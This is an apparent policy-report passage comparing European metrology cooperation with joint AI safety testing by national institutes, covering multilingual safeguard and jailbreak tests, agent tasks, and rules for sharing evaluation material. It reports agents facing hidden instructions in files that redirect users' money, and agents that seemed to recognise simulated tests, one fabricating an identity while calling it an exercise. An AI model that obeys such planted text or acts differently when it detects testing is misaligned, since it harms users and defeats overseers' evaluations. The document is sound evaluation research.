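An institute also usually leads each project. The law behind the present Partnership, which EU Monitor reproduces, allows calls to reserve the leading role for institutes where strictly necessary. In 2022 the Partnership's advisory group asked for a trial in which outsiders would be encouraged to lead, and some later calls encouraged them to do so.

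Most of what governments contributed to the EMRP stayed in their own countries, so nobody had to persuade a finance ministry to pay for a laboratory abroad. Governments contributed a tenth of their €200 million in cash, in equal yearly instalments that didn't depend on how many projects their institutes won. The rest was in kind, meaning that the institutes used staff and equipment from their ordinary budgets for the joint projects.

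The European Metrology Research Programme used a virtual common pot, and the governments guaranteed a reserve of €100 million to stop empty national budgets from blocking good projects. The committee appointed "facilitators", who helped match the bids to national budgets before the experts saw them. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Metrology Research Programme* (2012), the first three calls followed the ranking without exception.

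Governments also paid the central running costs without EU help, though most didn't do so for the Joint Programming Initiatives. The EU had made its much larger contribution conditional on national commitments that included these costs. EMPIR's running costs came to about €25 million by the end of 2023, which was small compared with the €300 million available from the EU.

### Did the institutes change their own research?

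Before proposing the European Metrology Research Programme, the EU asked people online whether the institutes' research involved too much duplication. The European Commission's *Stakeholder consultation on the preparation of a European Metrology Research Programme (EMRP)* reports that 51% of the 162 respondents said yes, 40% said no and 9% had no opinion. Of all respondents, 54% were mainly involved in metrology research, 28% mainly used its results, and 49% lived in Germany. They were volunteers, not a representative sample, and their yes or no answers don't show what they counted as duplication.

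A much larger share, 82%, wanted the institutes to coordinate better, so at least 31% of respondents must have wanted more coordination without thinking that there was too much duplication. One respondent defended redundancy as "the basis for ensuring the reliability" of measured values, at least where the work didn't need huge facilities. This respondent thought that leaving a field to a single institute would lead to tremendous errors.

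Three years later, the official mid-term review, *Interim Evaluation of the European Metrology Research Programme (EMRP)* (Locatelli, Donard and colleagues, 2012), estimated that the programme influenced about half of national investment in metrology research. The review panel included a former director of the Dutch institute, who might have been sympathetic to the programme. But Angus Hunter, who drafted the report, later wrote the much more critical evaluation of the Joint Programming Initiatives.

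The estimate of one half is less impressive than it sounds. It may go back to 2005, when 14 countries guessed that they could set joint priorities for up to half of their research budgets. EURAMET later tried to check the figure for EMPIR, using budgets from 18 countries that added up to €166 million a year, and got two answers:

- The countries committed about €38.6 million a year in kind, which is 23% of their budgets.
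- The whole programme was worth €600 million over seven years, or about €86 million a year, which is equal to 52% of their budgets.

The second figure includes the EU's €300 million, which was never part of the national budgets, so it measures the programme's size relative to national research rather than the share of national research it controlled. The Commission's 2025 evaluation nevertheless gives 52% in its main text as the share of national budgets that the programme coordinated or influenced, and explains the difference only in an annex.

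A quarter is still a lot compared with the ERA-NETs' joint calls, which took up less than 1% of European governments' research budgets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ERA-NET one covers every field of research, but the measurement institutes had clearly put a far larger share of their own resources into joint work. The national shares ranged from 12% in Sweden and 16% in Germany to 68% in the Netherlands.

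The best evidence of programme alignment is that the EMRP devoted about half its budget to energy, the environment, health and new technologies. Locatelli and colleagues report that, in most cases, the national metrology programmes had never addressed these subjects. They also found that several countries had adjusted their national research to the joint priorities. They believed duplication had fallen too, but they relied on what the institutes told them and didn't count overlapping projects before and after.

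### Outsiders, small countries and EU money

Participants at a workshop during the 2008 consultation accepted that the institutes were "a closed shop", since less than 10% of metrology spending went to anyone else. The EMRP did little to change this. University researchers could take part at their own expense or apply for special grants, but the grants had awkward rules, and most institutes preferred to keep control of the programme. The shortage of outside researchers was also a scientific problem, because the institutes were strongest in physics and the new work on health and the environment needed chemists and biologists.

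From 2014, EMPIR funded outsiders directly, and about 70% of the organisations it funded had never taken part in an EU metrology programme. In 2017 an expert group still called for more openness, according to EuCheMS's *Expert Evaluation Joint Programming on Metrology Research*. Newcomers made up 10% of participations in the first three calls of the present Partnership.

Smaller countries had a different problem. Germany committed about €72 million to the EMRP, roughly 170 times as much as Estonia or Poland. Locatelli and colleagues concluded that the programme was strengthening the large institutes and widening the gap between them and the rest. Grants for researchers to move between institutes were meant to narrow that gap, but the large institutes didn't want to lose their experts and the small ones had nobody to spare. The first call funded only five of these grants.

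EMPIR later ran calls and training for less experienced institutes, but Albania, Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta did not take part in any funded project. Luxembourg's institute consisted of one person, who reportedly had no time even to attend training. Kenya would face a similar difficulty if the Network invited it to a joint exercise without providing staff or money.

The programmes also depend heavily on EU money. Countries told the 2011 review panel that they would commit significantly less if the EU stopped matching their contributions equally. The evaluators of the present Partnership thought the institutes were unlikely to agree on and carry out a European strategy without EU support. They were worried even about the newer specialist networks that member countries pay for directly. But British and Swiss institutes have joined Partnership projects with money from their own governments,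 so some countries value the work enough to pay for it, at least once the programme exists.

EU money can't fully explain the closer cooperation, because other Article 185 programmes had it too and integrated less. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Participation of the EU in research and development programmes* (2017) reported that Article 185 programmes were missing opportunities by limiting themselves to joint calls without much financial integration. Most of the evaluations it drew on suggested possible alternatives to Article 185, but it didn't list metrology among the programmes whose evaluations did so.

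Jarvis, who managed the metrology programmes, gave three reasons why they suited joint work: a common mission, a history of mutual trust and stable national funding. He had an interest in praising the programmes, but the review panel independently stressed trust and stable funding too. The institutes had cooperated through an informal association since 1987, and governments could commit budgets up to eight years ahead.

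AI institutes could also contribute staff time instead of cash, but their funding is much less predictable.

### How the institutes accept each other's results

The institutes rely on the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures, which supervises the international system of units, to have their measurements accepted by one another, because joint research doesn't oblige them to do so. The directors of institutes from 38 countries signed it in Paris in October 1999. Trade was an important reason for the arrangement, since a company whose instruments have a German certificate doesn't want to pay for another calibration in Japan.

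The arrangement has four main steps:

1. **Measure the same object.** One laboratory sends an object, such as a steel weight, to the others in turn. Each reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's result.
2. **Publish the differences.** The organisers calculate a reference value, and a public database shows how far each named laboratory was from it.
3. **Review claimed abilities.** Each institute lists the measurements it can make and how accurately. Experts from other institutes check these claims against the comparison results and other evidence, and regional organisations check that the institute has a proper quality system.
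4. **Accept certificates.** The institutes recognise each other's certificates for the measurements on the approved lists.

The first two steps depend on uncertainty as much as on the measured values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference value for a weight is 50 micrograms above one kilogram, give or take 6. A simple test divides a laboratory's difference from the reference value by the uncertainty of that difference:

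*E* = |*x* − *r*| / √(*U*² + *R*²)

Here *x* is the laboratory's result and *U* its stated uncertainty, while *r* is the reference value and *R* its uncertainty. This version assumes the two values are independent. If *E* is above 1, the laboratory's result is further from the reference value than the uncertainties readily explain.

| Laboratory | Result (micrograms above 1 kg) | Stated uncertainty | Difference from reference | *E* |
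|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| B | 65 | 8 | 15 | 1.5 |
| C | 75 | 30 | 25 | 0.8 |

Laboratory C passes, even though its result is furthest from the reference value, because it reported that its measurement was rough. Laboratory B claimed more accuracy than it achieved, so it fails despite being closer. A small institute without equipment as good as Germany's can therefore earn recognition for modest measurements, as long as it is honest about their limits.

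Instead of joining every worldwide comparison, a laboratory can take part in a regional one that includes a few laboratories from the worldwide comparison. The results of those few laboratories link the two comparisons, so a laboratory in Africa can find out how it compares with one in Asia even though they never measured the same object.

Recognition covers only the measurements on an institute's approved list. The arrangement isn't a treaty, so it can't force a regulator to accept a certificate.

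### How much of this would work for AI?

The idea of testing the same object carries over well to AI. AI models change within months, but the comparison tests the laboratories, so it doesn't need the latest model. The institutes could use one with published weights, such as GLM-5.2. Each would have an identical copy, which avoids the risk of damage that comes with passing a steel weight between laboratories. A closed model would be less suitable because its developer could change or withdraw it during the comparison.

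However, skill at testing an old model may not carry over to a new one. An institute that can get a chatbot to perform at its best may be poor at testing an agent that works for hours with many tools. Measurement institutes can often go years between comparisons of the same kind, but AI institutes would have to repeat theirs much more often.

A reference value would be harder to calculate for AI evaluations, which have no agreed unit like the kilogram. A score of 60% means only that the model completed 60% of a particular set of tasks under particular conditions. The institutes could all use the same tasks, but they still couldn't simply average their scores, because weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable than it is, whereas errors in weighing can go in either direction.

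Suppose four institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get scores of 30%, 32%, 35% and 60%. If four laboratories' measurements of a weight differed in this way, the fourth laboratory would appear to have made an error. In an AI test, the fourth institute may have used better tools. If the others check its records and find no cheating or scoring mistakes, the best estimate of what the model can do is 60%, rather than the average of about 39%, and the others need to improve their elicitation.

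For the same reason, AI institutes can state only part of their uncertainty. They can repeat a test to see how much the score varies by chance, but they can't easily tell how much of a model's ability the test failed to bring out. No AI institute is in exactly the same position as a laboratory like C, which knows that its measurement is rough.

AI safety institutes could still publish how far their results differed, which would show governments whose tests to rely on. A measurement institute can publish its full method without changing the weight of a piece of steel, but AI institutes would have to withhold from developers any test tasks they planned to use again.

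Reviewing claimed abilities would probably carry over best, because it doesn't need a universal unit. For example, an institute might claim it can test whether a model finds flaws in common web software, and specialists from other institutes could examine its tasks, staff and past results. Approval for such a narrow claim would be much more useful than a general verdict that the institute is good at AI safety. The approval would need to expire fairly soon, perhaps after a year, because the institute's methods could go out of date.

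Trust is a harder problem, partly because the Network dates only from 2024. Measurement institutes had worked together for decades before 1999, and the treaty behind the international system of units dates from 1875. The Network's American member also has instructions to support American industry, so others may wonder whether it can be neutral about Chinese models. But measurement institutes serve their national industries too. Blind comparisons and outside reviews are useful because nobody has to rely on an institute's own claims about its accuracy, so AI institutes could start using them before they fully trust each other.

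AI safety institutes shouldn't yet accept each other's conclusions automatically. A calibration certificate describes an instrument that should stay much the same for a while, but a finding that a model is safe may no longer hold once the developer updates the model or adds new tools. A more realistic first step would be to accept another institute's record of which tasks it ran, on which version of a model, with which tools, and what score the model got. The receiving institute could then decide for itself what the score means without repeating the test.

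## What have the AI safety institutes tested together?

The Network has run three joint testing exercises on AI models. Measurement institutes do something similar when they measure the same object and compare answers to find out whose results to trust. The AI safety institutes were mainly interested in method, and the scores are now out of date because the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Exercise | Subject | Models | Languages | Leaders | Who ran models |
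|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Maths, reading, performance across languages | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one test | United States, Britain, Singapore | The three leaders |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in different languages; cyber skills | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Singapore and Japan; Britain for cyber | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Britain |
| July 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks; cyber skills | Four main models, all unnamed | 9 | Singapore; Britain for cyber | Singapore, Britain, Australia, the EU, France, South Korea |

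### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They wanted to learn how to test a model together, so they chose an open model and three public benchmarks. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

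The three institutes' first scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points, even though they had all shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When staff shared their code and read the test records together, they found that the institutes had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final number from the text. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the model reaches the length limit before finishing or the software can't find the answer.

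After the institutes fixed these issues, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Singapore's first result had made the model appear to get almost three times as many problems wrong. But the institutes reached agreement by debugging together, so the final scores don't show that each would have got the right answer alone.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. All three scores may be correct, but the American one best shows what the model could do.

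The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, though the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers' help with such tests.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Members translated about 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements.

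Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaking prompts. But both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

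The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In these disagreements, the tested model had often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it.

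Translating the prompts didn't remove differences in national law. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright. Canada's institute, which assessed the Cantonese answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

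In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether the model's abilities changed with the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no cyber scores, but reports that agreeing on prompts and software at the start made reviewing the results much faster than in the pilot.

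### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The third exercise was the Network's largest, and every member except the United States took part. The American institute had received its new name and mandate the month before the results came out, which may have contributed to its absence, but that is a guess. The cyber tests still used American software to run Cybench.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't really send money or emails. There were three kinds of task:

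- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- **A harmless request with a trap.** A file might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent had to ignore or refuse that instruction without refusing the user's own request.
- **A harmless request that was easy to mishandle**, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

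Model A, a large closed model, passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, ranging from 33% to 57%. Model B, a smaller open model, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates were far lower than in the second exercise, but the models, tasks and definition of success had all changed. Seah and colleagues treat the comparison only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

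An agent could have a low pass rate because it was incompetent rather than dangerous. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's institute found that agents working in Farsi often failed to complete harmful actions because they struggled with the tools, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

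Combining the three kinds of task into one score hid large differences between them. Model A passed 57% of the French privacy tasks overall, but it passed 31% of those with a harmful request, 52% of those that were easy to mishandle and 92% of those with a hidden instruction. France's institute recommended separate pass rates for each kind of task.

Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These disagreements are about as large as the differences in pass rates between languages, so an institute that relied on a judge alone could easily rank the languages wrongly. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the human annotators in Mandarin.

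Sometimes a judge misunderstood the request. One classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had already begun to help, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. People also disagreed, for instance about whether an agent could safely send a patient's personal details to a doctor without anonymizing them.

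Testing agents in several languages also meant translating parts of the tools' code. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. Some details had to be replaced rather than translated. Kenya had written fraud tasks that mentioned M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, which the Hindi version changed to Airtel Money.

The simulated tools caused another problem, because in at least seven English runs the agents seemed to realise that the situation wasn't real. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. It is hard to know whether an agent like this would have refused in real life.

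### Agents and hacking

Britain led the cyber strand, working with Australia and the EU AI Office to test two open models, called E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results.

With standard instructions, Model E solved about two-thirds of the InterCode tasks but only a tenth of the Cybench ones. Model F did slightly worse on both. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools made little difference overall, partly because the models worked around the missing tool.

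The institutes also doubled the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The higher limit hardly improved Model E's results, because the model tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, while Model F usually stopped long before reaching it.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from its lowest to its highest value cut Model E's average InterCode score by 39% but changed Model F's little. (The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues therefore recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model.

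On roughly half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could be misleading. But the uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, so the institutes could have used half as much compute to test these models.

Staff also found faults in the tests themselves when they read the test records. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Not every fault made the task impossible, but the scores probably understate what the models could do. Canada, Kenya and South Korea, which did not run models themselves in this strand, helped to analyse the records.

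### Who designed the tests, and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. It has 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each of the three exercises, except for the United States in the third, which it missed.

They distinguish between design authority and infrastructure authority. An institute has design authority if it decides what to test and how to score the answers. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the resources the test needs, such as computing power, access to the model, data and money. An institute can have one without the other. It can also design only part of a test, as Kenya did when it wrote fraud tasks that Singapore ran and scored within its own framework.

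Singapore and Britain have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight members in two each. The table sorts the institutes by how many exercises they led, ran models in, or helped design.

| Role | All three exercises | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led | Britain, Singapore | – | Japan, United States | Australia, Canada, EU AI Office, France, Kenya, South Korea |
| Ran models | Britain, Singapore | Australia | EU AI Office, France, Japan, South Korea, United States | Canada, Kenya |
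| Led or designed new parts | Britain, Singapore | Australia, France | Japan, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Canada, EU AI Office |

By this count, the leaders always ran models too. Kenya assessed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new tasks and their tools in the third, but neither report records it running a model. In the third exercise, the EU AI Office instead ran cyber tests that others had designed.

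The distinction matters most after an exercise ends. Suppose a new model comes out and Kenya wants to know whether it would help people commit mobile payment fraud. Kenya already has suitable tasks, but it would also need computing power, access to the model and staff to run the test. If it has to ask Singapore, then Singapore will decide whether to run the test based on its own priorities.

Adan and colleagues call Kenya's position "extractive collaboration", meaning that Kenya contributed work to a test that others controlled. This seems harsh for a voluntary exercise in which Kenyan staff were co-authors. Canada, a much richer country, also has no recorded model runs, so national income can't fully explain why Kenya has none. Either institute may have preferred to work on languages and analysis. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents can't show whether an institute chose its role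 or had no other option.

The documents have other limits. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no role. Reports may also describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's, and a missing entry doesn't prove that an institute did nothing.

Official accounts disagree about who led the exercises. Vij and colleagues name only Singapore as leader of the multilingual tests, while the Network's earlier summary adds Japan. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and Britain as leaders of the third exercise, on agents, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan. Adan and colleagues count Japan as a leader only in the second exercise. If the Australian account is right, Japan helped to lead the third without any recorded model runs, which would be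 an exception to the pattern Adan and colleagues describe.

### Working in pairs

Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise by October 2026. The AI Security Institute reported that the members planned further guidance on testing agents when they met in Seoul that July, but it mentioned no new exercise. Several pairs of institutes have also worked together on their own.

The British and American institutes were the first to test models together. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two published their findings together. In 2025 both continued to work with the same companies, but often on different problems. For example, the American institute looked for ways to hijack OpenAI's agent, while the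 British one tried to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

Singapore and South Korea followed the agent exercise with their own test, announced in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). For more realistic conditions, they chose 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee's accounts. They looked for five kinds of data leak, including failures to recognise that a password is sensitive or that a message is going outside the company. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's full report (2026), the two institutes agreed on the agent's main features. Each then used its own test environment, so they could compare results without being exposed to all the same errors. None of the three agents they tested did every job both correctly and safely.

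South Korea has also worked with the United States on weapons risks. The Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) reported that about 30 of its researchers met 11 Americans for four days in January 2026 to discuss how AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The visitors came from the State Department, the American AI institute and two national laboratories. The meeting followed one in California in August 2025.

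The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. Japan presented a project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japanese, and South Korea described its work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. They also discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. The institutes announced no signed agreement or plan for joint work, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, "Japanese and Korean AI safety bodies hold first joint technical meeting"). So far their cooperation is an exchange of information, the first of the four steps that the European Commission described for its research networks.

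Pairs of institutes have two main advantages over the full Network. A developer may be willing to show an unreleased model to two institutes it already works with, but not to ten, especially when one of the ten can fine it. Two governments can also discuss weapons risks in more detail if they already trust each other with secrets. Neither advantage applies when the model is open and the tasks are harmless, because any member can use them.

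Working in pairs also has drawbacks. Ten members could form 45 pairs, and if each made its own arrangements, they could easily repeat one another's work without knowing it. Pairs also have fewer languages and less local knowledge to draw on. Singapore and Britain could have run the agent exercise by themselves, but they would have had to find someone else to check the Kiswahili answers and write the tasks about M-Pesa.

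## Which parts of an evaluation can be shared?

Thurnherr reports that when the Network first met in November 2024, its members promised to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate". That wording lets each institute decide what to withhold. An institute can share its software at almost no risk, but it can rarely give anyone else access to an unreleased model. Methods, test tasks and results are harder to share than software but easier than model access.

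### Software

The British institute's testing platform, Inspect, is the easiest part of an evaluation to share because it is open-source. Anyone can use it without writing new code to send questions to a model, handle errors and record the answers. Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, also come with many public benchmarks. *Best Practice*, the guidance for evaluators that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, recommends such tools because they reduce programming mistakes and make a test easier for others to repeat.

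Little prevents institutes from sharing this kind of software, since it contains no company secrets or instructions for making a weapon. But the receiving institute still needs engineers and computing power to run it. In 2024, Britain and Canada tried to meet both needs by agreeing, in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, to exchange staff and share computing resources. Britain also offered the Canadian institute part of its priority access to a national computing facility for their joint research.

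### Methods

General advice on how to test is nearly as easy to share, because nobody could misuse it. For example, the July guidance suggests splitting the tasks into three groups. The evaluator explores with a handful, adjusts the prompts and settings on most of the rest, and uses the last 20% to 30% only for the final score. An institute that instead tries out different prompts on a set of tasks and reports its best score on those same tasks will make the model look better than it is.

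Detailed elicitation methods are riskier to share, because a series of prompts that gets a model to plan an attack on a power grid will work just as well for a criminal as for a government tester. Thurnherr adds that such methods may help developers too, because research that makes AI safer is hard to separate from research that makes it more capable. A technique that brings out more of a model's ability in a test might also improve a rival's product.

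### Test tasks

Some tasks are dangerous in themselves. A biology test may contain questions about making a weapon, along with the correct answers staff need to mark the model's replies, and anyone who obtained the file would have those answers too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, recommends giving such datasets only to vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose. Others would get a description of how the evaluator built and checked the dataset, possibly with some artificial examples.

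Harmless tasks can lose their value if developers train models on them, a problem evaluators call contamination. Evaluators can put an unusual string of characters in a published file to help detect this later, but they can't reliably keep public material out of training data.

The Canadian institute suggests keeping some tasks private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private tasks. If a model solves 90% of the public tasks but only 60% of similar private ones, it has probably trained on the public tasks, so 60% is the better guide to its ability. Evaluators still disagree about how many tasks to withhold. The Canadian institute thinks the proportion has to be large, because a developer can use the published tasks to generate many similar ones and train on those.

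Sharing private tasks with nine other institutes stops short of publishing them, but every extra copy makes a leak more likely. The developer may also see the tasks whenever an institute runs them on the developer's servers. An institute that lends its tasks therefore has to trust the borrower to get the developer to promise not to keep them.

### Results

Results can contain trade secrets, such as how well an unreleased model performs or where its safeguards fail. Thurnherr warns that a company may stop confiding in an institute that spreads this information too widely. The British and American institutes depend on voluntary agreements for access, so they could lose much of it and have fewer results to share with the other members.

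Some results are also a security risk. If an institute finds that a model is unusually good at one step in making a pathogen, the finding might point a terrorist group towards a method it hadn't considered. The American institute can test in classified settings, but it can't simply send classified findings to all nine of its partners.

The EU AI Office also has legal duties. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and others who apply the Act, to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. The Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. But the British and American institutes aren't regulators, so this exception may not cover them. The AI Office may therefore have less freedom than the other members to share information, even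 though it has the strongest powers to demand it.

### Access to unreleased models

Access is the hardest part to share because the institute doesn't own the model and can't extend the developer's permission to another government. Each additional user also gives thieves another way to steal the model's weights. With the weights, they could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer would lose something that cost a great deal to make.

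An institute without access to a model could send its tasks to an institute that has access and ask for the scores. The second institute would still need the developer's permission to report the scores, and the first would have to trust it to run the tasks properly.

### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr's 2025 paper proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. For any information that would be useful to share, they would ask:

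1. Could it include a company's proprietary information?
2. Could it help someone build more capable AI, or increase national security risks, if it leaked?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institute doesn't share the information with the whole Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case according to its country's priorities.

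Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons about running an institute; standards for testing and for managing risk; test software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Early research findings; detailed test methods; forecasts of what AI will be able to do; results of post-release tests; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out |
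| "High trust" | Results of pre-release tests, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; weights and other proprietary information; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Britain's comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on cyber tasks is a good case for trying out the scheme. Thurnherr's paper predates the model, so the answers below are only one way of applying the two questions.

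| What Britain might share | Proprietary? | Risky if leaked? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headline finding | No | No | Share |
| Scores for each type of attack | No | Unclear | Case by case |
| Full records of successful attacks | No | Yes | Withhold, or tell a trusted ally |
| A similar headline about an unreleased closed model | Yes | Unclear | Withhold, or tell a trusted ally |

The scheme gives sensible answers here, but only after the result is split into smaller parts. Thurnherr's list puts all results of post-release tests in the gray area, while the two questions immediately show that the main finding can be shared. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and expects narrower ones to leave fewer answers unclear.

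A bigger weakness is that the second question covers both danger to the public and loss of a country's lead in AI, and sharing can cause one without the other. For example, a better elicitation method might be safe for all ten institutes to use and still help a foreign company catch up. An institute instructed to support its national industry, like the American one, could use the second question to withhold almost anything useful.

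The questions also don't cover contamination. A private set of school maths problems contains no trade secrets and wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so the institute would share it by default. But if the problems leaked and developers trained on them, the test would be worthless. The institute could fix this by adding a third question, whether the information could lose its value if developers saw it.

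### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute presumes "maximum transparency", so evaluators need a reason to withhold anything. At a minimum, they should report what the test was for, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. The institute accepts three reasons for withholding details: the dataset is dangerous, people could use the details to learn how to attack a model, or publication would spoil the test.

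What an evaluator discloses also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand and assess the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the exact weaknesses, to fix the model.

The two papers would lead to different decisions about jailbreaks. The Canadian institute says evaluators could securely send descriptions of jailbreak methods to members of the Network. Under Thurnherr's scheme, the answer to the second question is yes for any method that would clearly help attackers, so Britain or America would keep it from most members. The Canadian approach makes sense if all ten institutes can keep the methods secret, but sharing with a smaller group is safer if some can't.

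The Canadian paper covers contamination, which Thurnherr's questions leave out, but it doesn't discuss trade secrets or access agreements. This makes it less useful to the institutes with the most early access to models, which have to keep developers willing to cooperate. Canada may also find openness easier to recommend because it has less early access to lose and probably more to gain from other institutes' results.

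### When a shared score is no use

An institute may be unable to use another's result without knowing how it was obtained. In the Network's pilot exercise, the three institutes' scores on one reading test differed by more than nine points because the institutes used different prompts. Anyone who saw only the highest and lowest scores might have thought they came from different models.

Scores can differ even when the model does exactly the same thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks. It solves 20 tasks every time, another 40 in three of the ten attempts, and the remaining 40 never. An institute could summarise this in at least three ways:

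| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 60% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 32% |
| Tasks solved in most attempts | 20% |

All three scores are correct. The first matters most if an attacker can easily keep trying, while the third is more relevant to a company that wants a reliable assistant. But if one institute reports 32% and another reports 60%, a minister could conclude that the second model is almost twice as capable, when the two models might be identical.

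The institutes could avoid this problem by sharing how many times the model solved each task. The receiving institute could then apply whichever rule it needed. An entry such as "task 17: three successes out of ten" reveals very little about the task, so institutes could often share these counts even when the tasks are secret.

Other differences are harder to correct for. If the first institute gave the model poor tools, nobody can calculate from its scores how well the model would have done with better ones. Two institutes that access an open model through different companies may also test versions with the same name but different abilities. A company that runs the model for customers sometimes stores its weights less precisely to save computing power, or limits how much text it can handle.

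Statistical uncertainty covers only part of this. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range to expect if the evaluator had picked a different 100 questions of the same kind. It doesn't account for different prompts, tools or scoring rules, so two institutes could each publish a narrow interval and the intervals might not overlap.

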